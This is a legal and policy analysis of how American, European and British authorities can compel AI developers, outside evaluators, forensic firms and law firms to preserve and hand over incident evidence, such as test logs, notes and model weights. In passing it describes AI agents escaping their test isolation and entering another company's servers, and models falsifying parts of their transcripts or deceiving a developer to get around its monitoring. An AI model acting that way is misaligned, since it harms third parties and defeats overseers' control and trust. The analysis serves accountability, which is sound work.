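In the invented case, the developer should assume that showing the legal memo to the evaluator ends attorney-client privilege over it. The memo may also be protected as work product, because it assesses liability after an incident, and that protection could survive if the evaluator has firmly promised to keep the memo secret. Showing the memo to the regulator would probably end both protections, because the regulator may soon be the developer's opponent.

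Suppose lawyers commissioned the forensic report because of a threatened lawsuit, so it began as work product. The developer could probably show it to the evaluator under a strict contract, at least if the D.C. Circuit's approach applied. But if the developer volunteered it to the regulator, a company that the model had attacked could demand a copy and use it to claim damages. That gives the developer a reason to withhold the report, even if it has nothing to hide from the regulator.

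The developer could avoid this by writing a separate factual account for the regulator and supplying the raw logs with it. Boudin confined his ruling to the documents MIT had disclosed, and Rule 502 would normally keep the waiver from extending to the report. But if the account left out the forensic firm's worst findings, a judge could decide that fairness required the developer to produce the report as well.

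## Can a regulator order the custodian to produce, or only the developer?

An American regulator can usually order either the custodian or the developer to produce records. A custodian normally has to produce the records it holds, even if they came from someone else, and a developer may have to retrieve records it left with a custodian. The extent of the developer's duty depends on its contract with the custodian and on how the court defines control over the records.

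### Records in somebody else's hands

Under the federal rules for lawsuits, a party must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control", and the FTC Act uses the same phrase for civil investigative demands. A developer may therefore have to produce a copy on an evaluator's server if it controls that copy. Courts define control in two main ways.

The stricter courts ask whether the party told to produce a record has a legal right to obtain it on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), companies suing over price-fixing wanted a trade association's files. The Swiss firm in the Coopers & Lybrand accounting network held them, but the companies had served their subpoena on the American firm. The Ninth Circuit refused to make the American firm produce the files because the Swiss firm was a separate business and could lawfully have turned down its request. The judges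 reasoned that ordering a firm to produce documents it has no right to obtain will often be futile.

Other courts treat the practical ability to get a record as control over it. Investors in *In re Flag Telecom Holdings* (2006) had sued a telecommunications company and its executives, but after a bankruptcy the files were with a successor company that the investors had not sued. A federal court in New York held that one defendant, a senior officer at the successor, controlled the files because he could get them in practice, whether or not he was legally entitled to them.

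Suppose an evaluator has never promised to give a developer its notes but would probably send them if asked, because it hopes to be invited back. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the developer could say that it has no control over the notes, but a judge in New York might order the developer to ask for them.

The Sedona Conference, an American institute where judges and litigators study legal procedure, recommended the legal-right test in its commentary on possession, custody or control (2016). It argued that the practical-ability test can penalise a party for failing to produce records that the holder was free to withhold. A regulator might reply that the stricter test lets a developer leave unfavourable records with a friendly third party and give up the right to retrieve them. This would achieve little if the regulator can order the third party to produce them, but it could work if the third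 party is abroad.

An agency that orders a company to produce documents held by someone else also has to prove that the company controls them. In *U.S. International Trade Commission v. ASAT, Inc.* (2005), the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a subpoena to an American subsidiary for its parent companies' files because the Commission had not shown that the subsidiary could obtain them. A regulator that has never seen the contract between a developer and an evaluator could fail in the same way, so it should demand the contract early.

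### How the contract changes the answer

A contractual right to obtain documents can be enough to give a company legal control of them, even when another company holds them. *In re NTL, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2007) concerned a cable company that had split in two. Investors sued one of the resulting companies, but the other kept most of the old files. The separation agreement entitled the sued company to any documents it needed to meet its legal obligations, so the judge held that it controlled them and penalised it because the other company had failed to preserve emails. A developer with a similar right to an evaluator's logs could be penalised if the evaluator deleted them.

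| Contract term | Effect on the developer | Effect on the custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Developer may demand its material back | Must retrieve it under either test | Must produce it while it still has it |
| Developer may inspect or copy the custodian's files | Probably controls the files it may copy | Must produce them |
| Evaluator owns its notes and need not share them | No control under the legal-right test; arguable under the other | Must produce them |
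| Evaluator may only view files on the developer's systems | Must produce them | Probably has only its own notes to produce |
| Evaluator must delete its copy when the work ends | Must produce the original, if it survives | Has nothing to produce after a proper deletion |

A contract clause giving the developer ownership of the logs does not excuse an evaluator from producing its copy. Possession is enough, as it was for the lawyers in *Fisher*.

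Cloud hosts are an exception because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts their disclosure of customers' stored content. Many hosts insist on a criminal search warrant, which the FTC cannot obtain for a civil inquiry. The agency will usually do better to order the developer to download its own files. A federal judge approved a similar approach in *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), where a messaging company had stored city officials' texts. The judge treated the texts as within the city's control because the city could consent to their release.

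### The FTC's power over custodians

Section 57b-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the FTC serve a civil investigative demand on any person it has reason to believe has relevant material or information, even if that person is not under suspicion. The agency sends these demands to third parties as well as to the targets of its investigations (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Blocking Their Own Shot*, 2025).

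The FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices applies to corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, so a genuine charity is largely outside it. But the Act's section on demands for evidence defines a "person" to include any legal entity. METR, a nonprofit, could therefore have to give the FTC evidence about OpenAI even if the FTC could never sue METR itself for deception.

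Nonprofits have contested this power. The FTC refused to withdraw a 2022 demand on a children's cancer charity (Wilson, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). The American Academy of Pediatrics later sued over a demand about its statements on medical treatment for transgender minors, arguing that the agency had no authority to investigate a nonprofit's noncommercial scientific speech (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission*). The FTC withdrew that demand and two others in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Refocuses Investigations of Three Transgender Health Groups*, 2026). An evaluator could make the same argument about its published research, but that argument would be less persuasive if the FTC wanted evidence about a company's commercial product.

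A recipient has 20 days to petition the Commission to limit or quash a demand, or less if the deadline for answering comes sooner. The petition normally becomes public, so an evaluator that files one reveals that it has received a demand. The Commission decides these petitions itself, so the recipient has limited hope of success. It denied petitions from the pediatricians and from Media Matters, a watchdog that monitors conservative media.

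If the recipient still refuses, the agency has to persuade a federal judge to enforce the demand. The usual test comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), where the FTC wanted salt producers to report on their compliance with an earlier order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. A court should enforce the demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. An evaluator that tested the model under investigation would have trouble disputing relevance.

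FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would sue a company without waiting for it to answer a demand if he already had enough evidence, and would go to court to enforce the demand if he didn't, according to MLex's *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*.

Judges have been more willing to intervene when they distrust the agency's motives. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand on Media Matters as probable retaliation for its criticism of Elon Musk and his company X. The FTC eventually promised never to send a similar demand (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever*). In May 2026 Judge Boasberg, who had decided the Clark Hill case, blocked demands on two medical societies for similar reasons.

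That protection is narrow. The FTC later sued one of the societies, WPATH, in Texas, and Boasberg refused to stop the case. His injunction covered only the demand he had found likely to be retaliatory, and WPATH might still have to hand over the same information in the lawsuit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH) Can't Go to D.C* (2026). For the same protection, an evaluator would need similar evidence that officials were punishing it for its views. A demand for the logs of a real incident, also sent to the developer, would look much more like an ordinary investigation.

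### What an evaluator could have to hand over

In the hypothetical case, the evaluator holds the weights and the raw test logs, and the FTC could demand both. The evaluator could offer to run the model for investigators on its own machines instead of sending the weights. The agency might well prefer this because it wouldn't have to guard the weights itself.

An evaluator that kept only notes has to produce those notes, its drafts and its messages to the developer, but it does not have to recreate transcripts it never took away. It may have more material than it realises. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to report on personalised pricing, using a definition of "document" that covered chats, employees' own devices and content in AI services such as Claude and ChatGPT, according to The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*. Under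 a similar definition, the prompts METR's reviewers gave their AI analysts and the analysts' answers would count as documents if the reviewers had kept copies.

An evaluator's duty to produce files is least certain when she works on the developer's laptop. The developer plainly has the files and must produce them. An FTC lawyer could argue that an embedded evaluator who can open a file also has the practical ability to produce it. But the defendant in *Flag Telecom* was a senior officer of the company that had the files, while an embedded evaluator is an outsider whose contract may forbid copying and whose account the developer can switch off. If she has taken the laptop home, she might physically possess whatever is saved on it. A regulator can avoid much of this argument by ordering both organisations to produce the files, so that neither can refer the regulator to the other.

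An organisation that receives a demand for testimony must choose people to speak for it, and those people must prepare to answer with what the organisation knows or can reasonably find out. Witnesses may bring a lawyer and may refuse to reveal privileged communications. Testimony could cover what a developer's employees told an evaluator, what the evaluator saw on screen, and which requests for data the developer refused. It is a poor substitute for logs, because no reviewer could reproduce from memory 1,300 transcripts, many of which an AI read for her.

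A demand on a custodian alone may leave large gaps. When the FTC announced the pricing orders, it criticised its own 2024 study for examining only intermediaries, and said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". An evaluator's files may similarly reveal a dangerous result but not what the developer's managers did about it.

### Nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets

A nondisclosure agreement cannot override a court-enforced order. In *EEOC v. Astra USA, Inc.* (1996), the First Circuit upheld an injunction against settlement terms that barred employees from helping the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The court thought the public interest in the agency's work outweighed the company's interest in silence.

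The evaluator faces more legal risk if it answers an agency's demand before a court has ruled. Many confidentiality clauses allow disclosures that the law requires, but in the Media Matters case the FTC argued that a demand creates no legal obligation until the agency seeks to enforce it in court. The judge rejected that argument, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. A developer could still use it to claim that an evaluator broke its contract by answering promptly. The evaluator would be safer with a clause that expressly allows it to answer an agency's demand without waiting for a court ruling.

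The contract may also require the evaluator to warn the developer before handing over evidence. The agency may have no such duty. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the SEC need not tell the target of an investigation about subpoenas to third parties. Even a developer that gets a warning has limited options, since the FTC's petition procedure is for the recipient of the demand. The developer may have to persuade the evaluator to object, or ask a court to hear its own objection.

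Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to refuse, but the evaluator can use it to negotiate how the regulator sees the material, for example on an encrypted drive or by inspection at the evaluator's office.

### Burden

Burden is a better argument for an evaluator with a small staff. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit required the recipient of a demand to show that it would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal operations. A nonprofit with a few dozen employees could meet that standard much more easily than Texaco, an enormous oil company. PPC Land's *FTC targets media rating companies in sweeping industry probe* reports that, in a 2025 investigation of organisations that rate news outlets, Ad Fontes Media and others had less than 30 days to collect over five years of records. Ad Fontes's chief executive called the request excessive but said the company would comply.

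Searching the files with AI may help an evaluator less than it hopes. Mondaq's *FTC Issues Rigorous Requirements On Using AI-Assisted Review Or Technology-Assisted Review* describes instructions that the FTC has recently attached to some demands. A recipient that uses these tools must find at least 75% of the relevant documents, and at least 75% of what it produces must be relevant. It must also disclose its prompts and collect all the files before it starts the search. Arguing that a demand is too burdensome usually leads to a narrower demand or a later deadline, and an evaluator could reasonably offer the records of one incident first.

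### Do researchers have special protection?

The best precedent for an evaluator that wants to protect its notes is *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998). Two business professors, Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard, had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of the software company Netscape for a book about its competition with Microsoft. They had promised confidentiality. While defending itself against the government's antitrust case, Microsoft subpoenaed their notes, tapes and transcripts.

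The First Circuit let the professors withhold their research materials from Microsoft. Judge Bruce Selya compared academics doing research before publication to journalists, who would lose sources if courts routinely made them hand over their notes. The protection was qualified, so he weighed Microsoft's need against the harm to research. The balance favored the professors because Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself and the professors had no stake in the lawsuit.

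An evaluator interviewing a developer's staff for a public report is in much the same position, and could also argue that the regulator can question those employees directly. That argument is stronger for interview notes than for raw logs, especially if the evaluator has the only surviving copy of the logs.

The Seventh Circuit went further in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Allen* (1982). Dow wanted the working papers and raw data from unfinished studies of a toxic chemical's effects on monkeys, for use in a federal pesticide hearing. The court refused to enforce the administrative subpoenas, partly because early disclosure could have damaged the research. An evaluator in the middle of an experiment could cite this case to ask for a delay.

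Both subpoenas were meant to help a private company defend itself, and researchers have done worse against the government. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a privilege for a university's confidential tenure reviews when a federal agency was investigating discrimination. In 2012 the First Circuit, which had decided *Cusumano*, also rejected an attempt by researchers on a Boston College project to stop British police from obtaining interviews with former Irish militants. A year later it cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11 because the others were not relevant enough. An evaluator facing the FTC would probably also lose a general claim to confidentiality but keep some of its files.

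### Volunteering evidence

An evaluator's employee might want to warn a regulator before any demand arrives. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), which Congress enacted in 2016, an individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be solely for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law.

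The immunity covers individuals, so an evaluation organisation may not be able to rely on it. An employee who reports only that a model is dangerous might not qualify, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. The section expressly removes liability only under trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue for breach of contract, although a judge might refuse to enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting wrongdoing. The section also does not authorise anyone to break into files.

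Even an employee with a good claim may have to prove it. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report wrongdoing. An employee who describes a suspected deception to the FTC and identifies the relevant logs is much safer than one who copies a whole server.

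Congress has protected some other organisations more generously. A 2006 law shields certain businesses from liability, including under a contract, if they volunteer material that they reasonably believe is relevant to deceptive practices. It covers courier services, payment providers and domain-name registrars, among others, but not AI evaluators. An evaluator that wants to help the FTC may therefore prefer to receive a demand, because the disclosure would be easier to justify if the developer later complained.

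### The FTC's AI inquiry

On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official said the agency was investigating the AI industry and planned to demand information and compel testimony. The official named Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry began that summer and concerns possible violations of the FTC Act.

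The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. In demands of more than 50 pages each, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. Those documents would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their own records showed. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively".

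On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. A spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By early November the agency had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

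METR is within the announced scope of the inquiry, but nobody has reported that it has received a demand. Curi said that only OpenAI and Anthropic had received demands for documents, and that more organisations would receive them later. METR may have received one since then without announcing it, as recipients don't have to. The unnamed people facing demands to testify could also include somebody at METR, though it would be unusual to count a nonprofit evaluator among "AI companies".

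FTC chairman Ferguson said in September that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae. The drafts and unpublished excerpts from the Hugging Face review in METR's files might support or complicate his view.

### Would such demands discourage outside review?

Developers let evaluators in voluntarily. A company that expects an evaluator's notes to reach the FTC may offer shorter visits, forbid note-taking or choose a less inquisitive reviewer, and its engineers may say less. METR and Redwood already worried that their review might discourage later invitations, and a demand for their drafts would add to that worry.

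Evaluators may become more cautious too. Leaders of WPATH testified that they had cut back educational programmes and changed their internal communications for fear of retaliation, according to The Advocate's *Federal judge blocks FTC probes into trans medicine groups*. In its own lawsuit against the FTC, the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that rates news sites for disinformation risk, described serious losses, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. But it said its funding problems began in November 2024, months before it received a demand, so the demand cannot explain all of them. Both organisations also believed that officials were punishing them for their opinions. An evaluator that receives a narrow request for evidence about someone else's model has less to fear.

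Company auditors have worked under the threat of subpoenas since *Arthur Young*, but companies need an auditor's approval far more than AI developers need an evaluator's. If a developer kept evaluators out to avoid that threat, the FTC could still demand the raw logs from the developer itself. The developer would mainly prevent an outsider from creating notes and analysis, and would lose the credibility that outside review brings.

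Developers' behaviour since September gives some support to this reply. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access about two weeks after the FTC official named METR, and OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. But both companies were under heavy pressure to accept outside scrutiny, and no demand on METR had become public. They might stop granting such access if a regulator demanded every note METR has ever taken.

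The FTC could reduce the risk by asking developers for raw records first and asking evaluators only for what the developers cannot or will not supply. It could also tell evaluators in writing that they are witnesses, not targets. *Fight, Don't Fold*, an account by Media Matters' president in The National Memo, says the agency gave the group written assurance that it was not the target of any investigation, but only after a year of litigation.

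## What do American AI laws and bills require to be kept and handed over?

California and New York require AI developers to publish safety documents and report certain incidents. Neither state requires evaluators to keep their records or show them to officials, so a regulator that wants those records still needs a subpoena or a demand like the FTC's. Congress is considering several bills that could change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed on records, and would require some evaluators to keep their supporting material for five years and give federal officials access to it.

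### California and New York

SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

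New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the amended version borrows much of its wording from California's law. The two laws share several definitions, including the revenue test for large developers, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal rules by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident.

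| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| What the developer must keep | Text it redacts from published documents, for five years | Apparently the same | Redacted text, audit reports and material supporting assessments |
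| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Must an evaluator keep records? | No | No | Yes, if it is a licensed verifier |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that removes a test result from a published report to protect a trade secret must describe the redaction and keep the removed text. The developer doesn't have to keep the logs behind the result. The law also gives officials no right to see the unredacted version on request, so the attorney general would need a subpoena to get it.

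The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have been more useful to an investigator because it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The amendments appear to have dropped this duty.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator's logs could be the best proof of a violation, but the law doesn't require anyone to keep them. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain developer employees who work on serious risks. METR's staff at Anthropic have company laptops and desks, but the protections probably don't cover them because Anthropic doesn't employ them.

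Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of the new rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. No auditor holds records under that requirement yet. Connecticut's narrower law covers whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale, which is the main reason Goyal and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

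The fourth kind requires no harm, and here their conclusion is less certain. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's test encouraged models to hack, which is different from encouraging them to deceive OpenAI, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion does not apply.

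She would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. METR found small falsifications in some transcripts, which may or may not be enough to prove this. OpenAI holds the full transcripts, so in practice the company decides whether it has a reportable incident, using evidence the state has not seen.

FRONTIER's definition is broader. It includes unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and it keeps the category for deception. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report an attack in which its agents escaped their isolation and entered another company's systems. The reporting deadline would run from when the developer had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had happened, so the developer could not wait until it had finished investigating.

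A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have covered the attack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also applies only to systems offered to third parties, and the attack involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's servers, but that would not resolve the problem that the model was unreleased.

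### California's subpoena to OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. On October 1 he announced an investigative subpoena for more details about the security and risks of the company's models, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Bonta did not need a reportable incident under SB 53 to do this. California attorneys general usually issue investigative subpoenas under sections 11180 to 11191 of the state's Government Code, which let the head of a state department investigate suspected violations of any law within its jurisdiction. If the recipient refuses, the department can ask a state court to order compliance. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court applied much the same lenient test to these subpoenas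 as federal courts apply to the FTC's demands.

Bonta said developers have a legal responsibility not to commit or enable cyberattacks, including "during model testing and development". That theory would cover the Hugging Face attack whether or not SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies. He may still have trouble finding a statute that makes a company liable for what its models did in a test that went wrong, but investigators can seek evidence before they decide what to charge.

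The same power can reach custodians such as METR, which is based in Berkeley. Bonta could therefore subpoena METR's notes and drafts from the Hugging Face review without going outside California. He could also question the people who dealt with the reviewers. Duball reports that one of the three researchers OpenAI fired confirmed having been the company's point of contact with METR and Redwood. That person may know which files the reviewers asked for and did not get.

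Organisations affected by OpenAI's models are another source of evidence, besides OpenAI and its evaluators. On September 30, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations after its models bypassed security controls or otherwise affected websites and services. Those organisations should have the notices, and some will have server logs of what the models did. They have less reason than a developer to fight a subpoena, and OpenAI doesn't control their records.

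### The White House accord

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and other large developers promised the White House that they would strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits. Duball calls this framework nonbinding, and Tam also treats the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who circulated an early version, called the commitments "a start", and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies would have to make them more specific.

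*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline doesn't make this voluntary promise legally binding. A company could also meet it by hiring an auditor who reads documents on a supervised laptop and keeps only the final report, so having an auditor doesn't ensure that the underlying evidence will be kept.

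The accord could still have legal effects. If a developer tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its models when none has, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. An auditor's contract would also be a specific document that a regulator could demand.

Without a statute behind it, a federal instruction to report AI incidents would have the same weakness as the accord, because a developer that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure more than a fine. The 2022 law on cyber incidents would seldom apply, and Tam notes that proposals for mandatory incident reporting and independent audits have yet to become law.

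That displeasure may still be enough to make a developer cooperate. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which senators asked for a statutory framework instead. But Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A developer waiting to release a model has a strong reason to answer the government's questions, whether or not it has to. Evidence obtained this way is less dependable than evidence obtained under a statute, because officials would have trouble enforcing a request that the company resisted.

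### Government evaluators or licensed ones?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would examine the evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. They would resemble bank examiners much more than METR does. Their notes would belong to the government, so the regulator would not have to subpoena a custodian or read its contract with the developer. But showing an evaluator a legal memo would probably waive privilege, so developers would have good reason to withhold their lawyers' files unless Congress added an exception like the one for banks. Most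 of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations for the testing. A licensing regulator has an advantage over the FTC because it can withhold approval until it is satisfied with the evidence, so a developer that holds back evidence delays its own release. This power is less useful after an incident, when the model is already in use and the regulator needs to find out what happened months earlier.

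FRONTIER, as introduced in July, has two systems of outside review that would leave very different records. One is a yearly audit of whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, required of those that had earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. The developer would have to give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but could require it to work on the premises and could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of material. The auditor could therefore leave with almost no record of the evidence it reviewed. The developer would have to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

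The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess the developer at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer could impose only reasonable security rules narrowly tailored to protecting its secrets, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. By comparison, METR and Redwood had to negotiate for much less access at OpenAI.

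Both the developer and the verifier would have to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary or the U.S. Attorney General on request. A verifier's subcontractors would have the same duties for their part of the work. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment, either to reproduce a finding or after an incident. State attorneys general who opt in would receive reports but would have no equivalent right to the supporting materials. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction he thought went too far.

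The July text doesn't define "supporting materials", so a verifier and a regulator could disagree about whether the term covers rough notes, or transcripts that stayed on the developer's computers. The fines for breaking the verification rules don't cover the duties to keep these materials and open them to officials. The Attorney General could seek an injunction, and a verifier could lose its licence, but neither remedy might do much to deter a developer that had already deleted the material. The audit and verification provisions also contain no rule on privilege. To avoid waiving privilege, a developer could argue that a legal memo was not "reasonably necessary" to an assessment.

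Some of this may change. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, published a summary of a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. The July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting, while the revision would let stronger state laws stand. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original, has not formally joined the new version. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

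Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The deadline is the same for verifiers under FRONTIER. Such a duty would help an evaluator that now has to weigh warning the government against keeping to its confidentiality agreement. It would help investigators less, because a warning covers only what the evaluator recognised as dangerous at the time.

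In the invented case, SB 53 would not stop the evaluator from deleting the weights and test logs when its contract ended. Under FRONTIER, a licensed verifier would have to keep the logs that supported its report, and probably the weights if it had needed them to reach its findings. The law firm and the forensic firm would have no such duty unless the verifier had hired them for part of the assessment. The ordinary rules on subpoenas would therefore still apply to the incident records in the law firm's files.

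## What can European and British authorities demand, and which files are closed to them?

The European Union can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and give officials access to the model, including its weights. It has no such power over an evaluator, a forensic firm or a law firm that holds the same evidence. Britain has no equivalent law, and its AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent for access. Because the two protect legal advice differently, the European Commission could probably obtain an American lawyer's memo that British regulators normally could not.

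### Documents and access to the model

The AI Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", usually its developer. Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can require the provider to supply the documents the Act obliges it to write and any other information needed to check compliance. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, those documents cover adversarial testing and serious incidents. The Act does not list raw logs among these documents, so the AI Office would have to request logs as additional information and explain why it needs them.

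Article 92 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*) allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Act is vague about how deep that access goes, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, is much more specific. The European Commission can ask for access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and access to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can tell it to switch off logging that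 would reveal what the officials looked at. METR and Redwood had far less access during the Hugging Face review, when OpenAI's staff ran the searches for them.

However, the AI Office may be too late to examine the model that caused an incident. It cannot use Article 92 to examine a version the developer has already deleted, and neither article lets it order a developer to preserve that version.

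A provider that refuses a request, gives a misleading or incomplete answer, or denies access risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can impose a fine without a court order, unlike the FTC, which would need one to enforce a demand. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

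Recipients cannot refuse a request on grounds of trade secrecy. Article 78 does require officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only what is strictly necessary, and to delete data, including logs, once they no longer need it.

### Evidence that an evaluator holds

Articles 91 and 92 impose duties only on the provider and its representative. In the invented case, the AI Office could order the developer to supply the test logs and give access to the weights, but it could not order the evaluator to produce its copies, even if the evaluator had an office in Brussels. If the developer had deleted the originals, the AI Office would have to ask the evaluator for help. The AI Office might argue that a developer with a contractual right to retrieve the logs must do so, but the Act has no phrase like the American "possession, custody, or control", and the EU's courts have not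 ruled on the point.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which governs large online platforms, grants a broader power. It lets the Commission demand information from any business that may know about a suspected infringement, expressly including the platform's auditors. The AI Office cannot simply use this power to enforce the AI Act. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, officials may use information obtained under one of these two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

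The gap could soon matter. In October 2026 Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, discussed incidents in which organisations had lost control of AI agents. She mentioned independent evaluators alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The evaluator may have the original records of such an incident, as with Irregular's test for Meta.

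An evaluator can volunteer its files, but the developer may then learn what it told the Commission. Under the implementing rules, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case that could lead to a fine agrees that the developer's side may see them. Named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the unredacted versions, but only after the Commission issues its preliminary findings. An evaluator that hopes the developer will invite it back therefore has reason to be cautious.

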